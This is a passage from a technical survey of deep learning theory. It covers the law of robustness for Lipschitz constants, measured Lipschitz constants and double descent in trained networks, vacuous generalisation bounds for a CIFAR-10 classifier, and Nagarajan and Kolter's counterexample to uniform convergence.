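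The rate is essentially the best possible, as the following construction shows. We can fit the data by placing a small bump at each sample, with height equal to the sample's label. On a high-dimensional sphere the samples are far apart, so the bumps need not be steep. Storing the bumps' positions and heights takes $N(d+1)$ numbers. With fewer weights, we can first project the inputs onto $p/N$ dimensions, which brings the samples closer together and makes the bumps steeper by a factor of about $\sqrt{Nd/p}$.

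### Conditions and constants

The theorem requires noise, since otherwise the target itself could fit every label with a small L. It also requires $d$ to be large compared with $cL^2\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$, and a sample large enough that

$$10^4\,k\log(8k/\delta) \le N\varepsilon^2,$$

where $k$ is the number of isoperimetric distributions in the mixture. For $\delta = 0.05$ and ten clusters, this means at least 738,000 samples even with $\varepsilon = 1$, the largest possible value. The theorem would not apply to MNIST's 60,000 images with one cluster per digit.

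Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, gives a version for a single isoperimetric distribution with explicit constants:

$$L \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{512}\sqrt{\frac{Nd}{cQ}},$$

where $Q$ is $p$ times a logarithm, plus $\log(16/\delta)$. With 60,000 samples, 784 dimensions and $\varepsilon = c = 1$, this forces L above 1 only for networks with fewer than 45 weights. The theorem therefore describes how L scales with $N$, $d$ and $p$, and its numerical values are of little use at this sample size.

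Peter also shows that some non-Gaussian inputs obey the same bound. If $Q$ is at most $61N$, the probability that a Lipschitz function of the input deviates by more than $t$ only needs to decay exponentially in $t$, rather than in $t^2$. For much larger $Q$, the bound can shrink by a factor of order $\sqrt{N/Q}$, and an example with heavier-tailed inputs shows that this loss is sometimes unavoidable.

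The weights must also be bounded, because a single real number with unlimited digits can encode all the labels. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with one adjustable weight and an activation function too complicated for them to describe explicitly. For N up to $2^d/100$, the network fits at least three quarters of N random labels with a Lipschitz constant of order $d^{3/2}$.

For networks with one hidden layer, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured that no limit on the weights is necessary. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves this up to a logarithmic factor for ReLU and other piecewise linear activations, with inputs that are Gaussian or uniform on a sphere. Each hidden unit creates a kink along a hyperplane, where the slope jumps. Kinks on different hyperplanes cannot cancel except where the hyperplanes cross. Since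 the slope stays between −L and L, no jump exceeds 2L. We can therefore rewrite the network with weights whose size depends on L, however large the original weights were, and cover the rewritten networks. With $m$ hidden units, L must be at least of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{N/m}$, up to the logarithmic factor. This matches the general result, because such a network has about $md$ weights.

For deeper networks with bounded weights, Bubeck and Sellke's general bound is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt D$, where $D$ is the number of layers. This factor disappears, up to logarithmic factors, if the product bound grows at most polynomially in the other quantities.

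### The result as a generalisation bound

Bubeck and Sellke also state their result as a bound on the gap. For a list of $M$ functions with Lipschitz constant at most L and inputs from a single isoperimetric distribution, the Rademacher complexity is at most of order

$$\max\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt N},\; L\sqrt{\frac{c\log M}{Nd}}\Big).$$

The term $1/\sqrt N$ accounts for the functions' means, which isoperimetry does not restrict. For networks with $p$ weights, the other term is of order $L\sqrt{p/(Nd)}$ up to logarithms, whereas counting weights gives $\sqrt{p/N}$. With $L = 1$ and $d = 784$, the first is 28 times smaller. The bound holds for any bounded Lipschitz loss. A network that fits noise has a gap of at least $\varepsilon$, so for large $N$ the bound again implies that $L$ is at least of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{Nd/p}$.

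Here a higher dimension reduces the slack, but for the whole Lipschitz class it increases it. The next table compares the two cases for $L = 1$ and 60,000 samples, omitting constants and logarithms.

| Input dimension | All Lipschitz functions, $N^{-1/d}$ | Networks with 100,000 weights, $\sqrt{p/(Nd)}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 784 | 0.99 | 0.05 |

These results do not conflict, because they concern different sets of functions. The Lipschitz class includes $L$ times the distance to the nearest training input. For 60,000 inputs on the unit sphere in 784 dimensions, this function is close to $1.3L$ at almost every new input, as isoperimetry implies, but 0 at every training input. Storing the training inputs takes $Nd$ numbers, about 47 million, and a network with 100,000 weights cannot do that for arbitrary samples. With $p = Nd$, the slack $L\sqrt{p/(Nd)}$ is of order $L$, so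 high dimension no longer reduces it.

The lower bound on L also depends on the assumption about the inputs. Wu and colleagues prove a version for networks with $p$ weights and any input distribution on the unit ball. A Lipschitz function may then vary by an amount of order L instead of $L/\sqrt d$, so the lower bound drops to order $\varepsilon\sqrt{N/p}$. They infer that a number of weights proportional to N may be enough for a smooth fit. Their theorem is consistent with this, but a weaker lower bound is not evidence that such a fit exists.

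The distribution-free bound is also weak on its own. Peter shows that, except with small probability, a class of networks can fit below the noise level only if $Q$ exceeds $N\varepsilon^2/1024$. For such a class, the bound of Wu and colleagues, which is about $(\varepsilon/32)\sqrt{N/Q}$, is never much above 1, and a function with $L = 1$ can already go from −1 to 1 across the unit ball.

### A speculative calculation for MNIST

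In 2021, Bubeck and Sellke compared their result with earlier experiments by Madry and colleagues, which trained networks of different sizes on MNIST to resist small changes to the pixels. Accuracy on perturbed test images jumped from roughly 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights, and reached about 95% at around 3 million. With $N = 60{,}000$ images and an effective dimension $d$ between 15 and 150, $Nd$ is between about 1 and 10 million. Bubeck and Sellke considered this far closer to the observations than the classical rule of one weight per sample.

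*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* calls its comparison with the MNIST experiments "highly speculative". Nobody knows the right effective dimension, and estimates from neighbouring images may not be relevant to isoperimetry. MNIST's labels contain little obvious noise, so the paper uses the error of a reasonably good ordinary model, a couple of per cent, as $\sigma^2$. The theorem concerns training error and L, whereas the experiments measured accuracy on perturbed test images. The experiments also limited the largest change to any pixel, not the Euclidean length of the change. The range of dimensions is also wide, and the jump in accuracy occurred below even its lower end.

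For ImageNet, they predicted that good robust models would need at least $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ weights, when robustly trained networks had $10^8$ to $10^9$. The prediction assumed 14 million images and an effective dimension about a hundredth of the number of pixel values. But they also cited an estimated dimension of about 40, which gives only $6\times10^8$ weights, within the range of the existing networks. With the usual training set of 1.28 million images, the same estimate gives $5\times10^7$.

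Bubeck and Sellke also pointed out that such large networks aren't needed if training stops once the training error reaches the noise level. The lower bound on L then no longer applies.

### Classifiers

The Lipschitz constant of a classifier's outputs depends on their scale, so a lower bound on it reveals little about the decisions. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, instead measure the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They consider a finite list of $M$ classifiers with $p = \log M \ge N$, and isoperimetric inputs. If one of them has a training error at least $\varepsilon$ below the best expected error on the list, its average distance to the boundary is at most of order

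$$\max\Big(\frac1\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{cp}{Nd}},\; \sqrt{\frac{c\log(1/\varepsilon)}{d}}\Big),$$

for small $\varepsilon$ and under mild conditions on the decision regions. They conclude that a large average distance requires $p$ of order $Nd$.

Isoperimetry also limits this distance. A classifier that divides the unit sphere in half by the sign of one coordinate has an average distance of only about $0.8/\sqrt d$, or 0.03 in 784 dimensions. Any classifier that assigns a substantial share of the inputs to each class has a distance of order $\sqrt{c/d}$ at most, whatever its size. For a single isoperimetric distribution, the theorem therefore mainly restricts classifiers that predict the same class almost everywhere except near a few training points. Von Berg and colleagues say their framework extends to mixtures of well-separated clusters, which allow balanced classifiers with larger distances.

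In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had a larger average distance to the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy also rose with width. All the networks had at least 99% training accuracy. These trends fit the theory, but the theorem gives only the size a network needs to fit the data smoothly and does not imply that training will find such a fit.

### Error under small input perturbations

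Bubeck and Sellke called the relationship between training error, L and error on perturbed test inputs a "fantastic open problem". More and colleagues study it by replacing the squared loss with its worst value within distance $\rho$ of the input:

$$\ell_\rho(x,y) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\rho}\big(f(x')-y\big)^2.$$

The robust training error and robust expected error are the averages of this loss over the sample and over the distribution. Moving an input by $\rho$ changes the output by at most $L\rho$, so a network with an ordinary training error of $\sigma^2-\varepsilon$ has a robust training error of at most $(\sqrt{\sigma^2-\varepsilon}+L\rho)^2$. Its robust expected error is at least $\sigma^2$. The robust gap is therefore at least

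$$\sigma^2 - \big(\sqrt{\sigma^2-\varepsilon}+L\rho\big)^2.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, $\varepsilon = 0.16$, $L = 1$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the ordinary gap is at least 0.16 and the robust gap at least 0.09. The lower bound on the robust gap is positive only if $L\rho$ is below $\sigma-\sqrt{\sigma^2-\varepsilon}$, which is 0.2 here.

More and colleagues also bound the robust gap from above. The worst squared loss near $x$ occurs where $f$ is either largest or smallest within distance $\rho$. Both values, as functions of $x$, have Lipschitz constant at most $L$. Combining them at most doubles the Rademacher complexity, and the squared loss multiplies it by at most 4. The complexity of the robust losses is thus at most 8 times that of the Lipschitz class, so the robust gap is also at most of order $L\,N^{-1/d}$ for $d\ge3$. A low robust training error therefore carries over to new inputs at the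 same rate as an ordinary one, which is slow in high dimensions.

They then repeat the analysis for functions whose robust loss has a mean square of at most $r$ over the distribution. The resulting lower bound on L depends on $\rho$, which leads them to conclude that the order of L changes when one looks only at functions with small error. For fixed $\rho$, the bound levels off at

$$\frac{\sigma-\sqrt{\sigma^2-\varepsilon}}{\rho}$$

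as N grows, or 2 in the example above. But the same functions also fit the noise under the ordinary loss, so their L must still grow like $\varepsilon N^{1/d}$. The levelling off comes from the lower bound on the robust gap, which becomes useless once $L\rho$ is large. The restriction to small $r$ has little effect on the rate, because it changes only a term of order $\sqrt{r/N}$, which is smaller than $N^{-1/d}$ for large N.

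These bounds do not involve the number of weights, so they cannot explain why larger networks resist perturbations better. More and colleagues note that including it would require a further assumption, such as isoperimetry. They leave open whether the bounds extend to the losses that classifiers normally use, and they do not test the bounds experimentally.

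## What measurements on trained networks show

According to the law of robustness, a network with about as many weights as training samples needs a large Lipschitz constant L to fit noisy labels, while a much larger network might fit them with a small L. In measurements from 2023, L rose and then fell in this way as network size increased, and test error mostly moved with it. The bounds themselves are less informative, because their slack is far above 1 for a real image classifier, and some even grow as the training set grows.

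### Measured limits on L

In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh bound L from above and below. Their upper bound is the product bound. Their lower bound is the maximum local stretch over the training inputs, where the local stretch at an input is the largest factor by which the network magnifies a tiny change to it.

A lower bound on a network's Lipschitz constant can be checked by brute force when the network has only two inputs. One such network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, was trained on 45 points in three classes. Its largest local stretch at the training points, which gives the lower bound, was 135.8. Searching a million points across the whole domain raised this only to 144.2, whereas the product bound was 389.1. The network was steepest along the decision boundaries, which ran close to the training points.

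For large networks the two limits are much further apart. The product bound for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 50 layers, was about $10^{27}$ before training on ImageNet, and the gap eventually reached about 40 orders of magnitude.

The lower limit depends on how many inputs one tests. For a trained ResNet-18, the largest stretch over all the ImageNet training images was about 279, but random subsets of 50,000 images gave 220 on average. Khromov and Singh also averaged pairs of the 1,000 images with the largest stretch, to test inputs between them. This raised the typical stretch by less than a factor of two. L is therefore probably much closer to the lower limit than to the product bound near the data, although sampling cannot prove this.

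### How L changes with width

Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, until the gradient of the training loss was close to zero. The table gives lower bounds on the networks' Lipschitz constants for one random seed.

| Width | Weights | Largest local stretch on training images |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,985 | 148 |
| 7 | 19,271 | 634 |
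| 10 | 38,870 | 756 |
| 20 | 153,340 | 172 |
| 30 | 343,410 | 124 |
| 40 | 609,080 | 106 |

The Lipschitz constant L peaks near the size at which the network has one weight per training image. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-100, with the classes merged into 20 groups, the lower bound on L, the product bound and the test loss all rose until about this size and then fell. Both L and the test loss therefore follow the double descent pattern.

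Between widths 10 and 40, the number of weights rises 16-fold and the stretch falls 7-fold. Bubeck and Sellke's lower bound, which is proportional to $\sqrt{Nd/p}$, falls 4-fold. The measurements are consistent with the bound, since L can fall faster than the bound as long as it stays above it.

Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, found the same pattern with a different measure. They averaged the squared stretch over the training images and took the square root, which gives a typical value instead of a maximum. They trained convolutional networks and ResNet-18s of 64 different widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with up to 20% of the training labels randomised. On CIFAR-10 with 20% noise, the smallest convolutional network that could fit every training label had width 14, and the smallest ResNet had width 5. Typical stretch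 and test error both peaked near these widths.

The product bound also peaked there. The typical stretch on test images and on random noise far from any real image peaked there too, which suggests that the whole function becomes flatter, not just the part near the training images.

### Correlation and cause

Both studies mainly report correlations. Changing the width affects other things besides L, including how quickly the network fits the data and how far its weights move from their initial values. Gamba and colleagues found that this distance also peaks near the smallest width at which the network can fit every label.

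The sign of the correlation between stretch and test error depends on what varies. Among networks of different widths, a larger stretch goes with a larger test error. Early in the training of a single network, the stretch grows while the test error falls rapidly, because the initial network is almost flat and has learned nothing. Across the inputs to one trained network, stretch and loss may be unrelated. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, Khromov and Singh found a correlation of only 0.03 between the loss on an image and the stretch at that image.

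Khromov and Singh changed L more directly by penalising the largest stretch over the training set while training a small network on MNIST1D, a dataset of 4,000 signals with 40 coordinates each. The test loss improved but the product bound hardly changed, so the bound can fail to reflect an improvement. The experiment is better evidence that flatness near the data helps, although the penalty may have affected the network in other ways.

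Khromov and Singh offer a partial explanation of the double descent. They split the expected squared error into the error of the average network over many random seeds and the variance between seeds. In their experiment on MNIST1D, the first part was nearly constant across widths, so the double descent came from the variance. They prove an upper bound on the variance that grows with the squares of the Lipschitz constants. The bound is loose, and without a matching lower bound it doesn't show that a large Lipschitz constant must cause a large variance.

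Gamba and colleagues relate the stretch to the network's sensitivity to its weights. Take a network with one output, and let $g$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the values entering the first activation. The gradient with respect to the input is $W_1^\top g$, whose length is at most $\|W_1\|\,\|g\|$. The gradient with respect to the first weight matrix is $g x^\top$, whose size is exactly $\|g\|\,\|x\|$. Therefore

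$$\|\nabla_x f\| \le \frac{\|W_1\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_\theta f\|.$$

If a network's output changes little under small changes to its weights, it must also change little under small changes to its input, unless $\|W_1\|$ is large. Gamba and colleagues extend this result to the curvature of the training loss. In their experiments, that curvature also peaked near the width at which networks first fit every label. Training might therefore favour a smaller Lipschitz constant L by finding weights where the loss is flat, but the inequality gives only an upper limit on how strongly the output responds to the input.

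### Noise, training time and output scale

Khromov and Singh shuffled between 0% and 100% of CIFAR-10's training labels to test the effect of noise. For a network of fixed width, the largest stretch first rose with the amount of noise and then fell. The rise matches the theory's prediction for networks that fit noise. The fall is consistent with their explanation that, beyond some noise level, the network can no longer memorise the labels and moves towards a flatter function. If the labels are completely random and the network cannot memorise them, its best prediction is a constant, for which $L = 0$. Among networks that could fit random labels, wider ones did so with a smaller stretch.

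L keeps growing during long training. For ResNet-50, the largest stretch grew roughly as the square root of the number of epochs (passes through the data) after epoch 60, while the product bound grew as the seventh power. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) models training as a random process and also derives that the upper limit grows without bound near convergence.

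Some of this growth may come from larger outputs rather than more complicated decisions. Khromov and Singh found that a network trained with cross-entropy had a much smaller Lipschitz constant after they applied the softmax, which converts outputs into probabilities.

### Transformers

The attention layers in transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs, so Khromov and Singh could measure only lower bounds for vision transformers. These lower bounds also showed double descent on CIFAR-10, as did the typical stretch that Gamba and colleagues measured.

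In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) instead changed the architecture so that an upper limit on $L$ exists, and enforced it by capping the norms of the weight matrices throughout training. A model with 145 million weights and $L \le 10$ predicted 21% of tokens correctly on internet text. To match a standard model's accuracy of 39.4%, they had to let the upper limit rise to $10^{264}$, though the true $L$ of their matching model may be far smaller.

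### The guarantee for a CIFAR-10 classifier

Finlay and colleagues' unpenalised CIFAR-10 network had a test error of 4.07% and a largest sampled gradient of 13.70. Training error cannot be negative, so the observed gap between test and training error is at most 0.041.

For a classifier with margin $\gamma$, data of intrinsic dimension $m$ and a domain of diameter $B$, the slack is of order

$$\frac{LB}{\gamma}\,N^{-1/m}.$$

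We make the following assumptions, most of which favour the guarantee:

- The sampled gradient of 13.70 is the true L, although it is only a lower limit.
- Pixels lie between 0 and 1, so $B = \sqrt{3072} \approx 55$.
- The constant in front is 1, and having ten outputs costs nothing.
- The margin is 10, and every training image reaches it.

For $m$ we use 13, the highest nearest-neighbour estimate for MNIST, and 26, the lowest for ImageNet. CIFAR-10's photographs are more varied than MNIST's digits but much smaller than ImageNet's images. The table also includes Khromov and Singh's network of width 40, with $L = 106$.

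| Dimension | $N^{-1/m}$ for N = 50,000 | Slack, L = 13.7 | Slack, L = 106 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 (all pixel values) | 0.996 | 76 | 590 |
| 26 | 0.66 | 50 | 390 |
| 13 | 0.44 | 33 | 260 |

Every entry is vacuous, and the smallest is about 800 times the observed gap. Reducing the smallest slack to 1 by adding data would take about $3\times10^{24}$ images. A real certificate would also have to replace 13.7 with an upper bound on L, such as the product bound, which is at least $10^{12}$.

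A larger margin reduces the slack, but the data limit how large the margin can be. The closest two CIFAR-10 images with different labels are about 2.7 apart, so a network cannot classify both with a margin above about $2.7L$. Setting $\gamma = 2.7L$ cancels $L$ and leaves a slack of about 9 for $m = 13$. This holds for any network that gives every training image the same minimum margin, whatever its value of $L$. Letting a few close pairs fall short of the margin would reduce the slack, but even in the most favourable case, $LB/\gamma = 2$, it is 0.87.

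Yu and colleagues tested the predicted rate on the representations of a five-layer network trained to compress and reconstruct MNIST digits. Between 100 and 1,500 samples, the Wasserstein distance fell roughly as a power of the sample size, at close to that rate. The rate is therefore not an obvious cause of the excess in the CIFAR-10 calculation. Most of that excess comes from $LB/\gamma$, which is 76 for the flatter network.

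### Bounds that grow with the training set

A vacuous bound could still be informative if it shrank at the same rate as the test error. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked whether bounds built from weight norms, including that of Bartlett and colleagues, do this. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST subsets of different sizes. They used one example per step and stopped when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10, so that networks trained on different amounts of data were comparable.

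| Quantity | Approximate growth with N |
|---|---|
| Test error | $N^{-0.43}$ |
| Distance of the weights from initialisation | at least $N^{0.4}$ |
| Product of spectral norms | $N$ |
| Norm-based bounds | at least $N^{0.68}$ |

Doubling the training set multiplied the test error by about 0.74 and the bounds by at least 1.6.

Measuring distance from a fixed point other than the initial weights would not have helped much. Nagarajan and Kolter trained two networks from the same initial weights on separate samples, and the distance between the trained networks grew with the sample size N, much as their distance from the initial weights did. Any fixed reference point must therefore get farther from at least one of them as N grows.

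The increase depends on how one trains. With larger batches the bounds behaved better.

Bounds for the whole Lipschitz class can also grow with the number of samples. If the product bound grows like N at a fixed margin, the slack $L\,N^{-1/m}$ grows like $N^{1-1/m}$. Using the lower limit on L instead does not reverse this. When Khromov and Singh increased the number of MNIST1D samples from 100 to 4,000, the largest stretch grew like $N^{0.37}$. Since 0.37 is more than 1/3, $L\,N^{-1/m}$ rises with N in every dimension $m \ge 3$. They did not divide by the margins, which may have grown too, so this comparison is less conclusive than Nagarajan and Kolter's.

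One possible explanation is that the network's outputs have large bumps at the training examples while its decision boundary stays simple, so margins on the training set don't represent those elsewhere. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) reports no strong evidence for this and investigates uniform bounds themselves as a possible cause.

### An example where every two-sided uniform bound fails

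Nagarajan and Kolter construct a case in which a loose uniform bound cannot be tightened in the usual way, by shrinking the class of functions it covers, even if the class contains only functions that training produces.

Each input has two parts, $x = (s, z)$. The signal is $s = 2y\,u$, where $y = \pm1$ is the label and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt N$. The noise $z$ has $q$ independent Gaussian coordinates with variance $32/q$, so its squared length is about 32. The classifier is linear, $f(x) = w_s\cdot s + w_z\cdot z$. It starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step per example to increase $y f(x)$, which gives

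$$w_s = 2N u, \qquad w_z = \sum_{i=1}^N y_i z_i.$$

The signal always adds $2Nu\cdot 2u = 4$ to $y f(x)$. The contribution of the noise depends on whether the input was in the training set. For a training example, $w_z$ contains the term $y_i z_i$, which adds $\|z_i\|^2 \approx 32$. Noise in a new input is almost perpendicular to $w_z$, and its contribution has standard deviation $32\sqrt{N/q}$, which is about 1 when $q = 1000N$.

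| Input | Signal | Noise | Total $y f(x)$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 | right |
| New example | 4 | about 0, give or take 1 | about 4 | almost always right |
| Training example with $z$ replaced by $-z$ | 4 | about −32 | about −28 | wrong |

The classifier has zero training error, and its expected error is about 4 in 100,000. But if we reverse the noise in its training sample $S$, it misclassifies every example in the resulting sample $S'$.

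A two-sided uniform bound limits how far the training error can be from the expected error in either direction, and it may fail on a share $\delta$ of samples. Because Gaussian noise is symmetric, $S$ and $S'$ are equally likely. If $\delta \le 1/4$, the bound must therefore hold on both $S$ and $S'$ for some samples $S$. The class contains the classifier trained on $S$, so the bound must also cover this classifier on $S'$. Its error on $S'$ is 1 and its expected error is almost 0, so the bound must allow a gap of almost 1.

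We cannot avoid this by counting the bad samples among the share $\delta$, because each classifier has its own bad sample, and together these samples are as common as ordinary ones.

The classifier in this example is linear, so its Lipschitz constant $L$ is the length of its weight vector, $\sqrt{4N + 32N} = 6\sqrt N$. The standard bound for linear functions is of order $L\|x\|/(\gamma\sqrt N)$. With $\|x\| \approx 5.7$ and $\gamma \approx 36$, the bound stays near 0.94 for every $N$, even though the classifier is almost always right.

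In a second example, Nagarajan and Kolter trained an ordinary ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to separate two classes of 1,000-dimensional inputs, which lie on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 around the same centre. As the number of training samples $N$ grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell like $N^{-1/2}$. They then moved every training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and switched its label. The new sample has the same distribution as the original, but the network misclassified every point in it. The decision boundary bulges around each training point far enough to include the nearest point of the other class, but new inputs almost never fall inside these bulges.

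They conjecture that large networks generally learn a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny irregularities around the training data. The two examples show that this can happen, but they don't establish that it is typical of practical networks.

### Replies

Reactions to the paper were mixed from the start. In the reviews NeurIPS published in 2019, one reviewer called its claim original but did not think it was correct. A later blog post, *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, treats the paper as decisive evidence against attempts to rescue such bounds by making them depend on the data.

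Nagarajan and Kolter state two limits of their result. First, a guarantee only needs to prevent the expected error from exceeding the training error by more than the slack, whereas on $S'$ the classifier's training error is far above its expected error. The argument might therefore not apply to a purely one-sided bound. It does apply to the covering and Rademacher proofs, because they give the same slack in both directions. Second, the argument does not rule out useful uniform bounds for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

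In *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) use a one-sided bound to study linear regression with noisy labels. They confirm that two-sided uniform bounds cannot explain why the smallest weights that fit the data predict well. A uniform bound over only the functions that fit the sample exactly can explain it. In Nagarajan and Kolter's example, this condition would exclude pairing the classifier trained on $S$ with $S'$, because that classifier does not fit $S'$. The nearest-sample argument for Lipschitz targets similarly benefits from an exact fit.

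*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2020) compares the trained classifier with a surrogate that depends less on the details of the sample. It applies a uniform bound to the surrogate and separately bounds the difference between the two. In the linear example, a natural surrogate is the same classifier with $w_z$ set to zero. This surrogate has few weights, so a uniform bound works well, and restoring $w_z$ changes only about 4 in 100,000 decisions on new inputs. Bounding the difference relies on knowing how the noise behaves, which is much harder to establish for a deep network.

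### Large comparisons of complexity measures

Around the same time, researchers began to test many proposed complexity measures together. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks with different settings, such as learning rate, batch size and depth. They tested how well more than 40 measures predicted which networks had the larger generalisation gap.

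Many measures based on norms predicted the generalisation gap poorly. Bounds based on the product of spectral norms, like that of Bartlett and colleagues, were strongly negatively correlated with the gap, so networks with larger bounds tended to generalise better. Measures of sharpness, meaning how much the training error rises when the weights change slightly, did best overall.

In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) objected that averages over many settings can hide consistent failures, so they looked at each measure's worst performance across different kinds of change, such as changes in width or training set size. Some measures predicted the generalisation gap well on average, but each of them was wrong about whether the gap would grow or shrink under at least one change in the settings.
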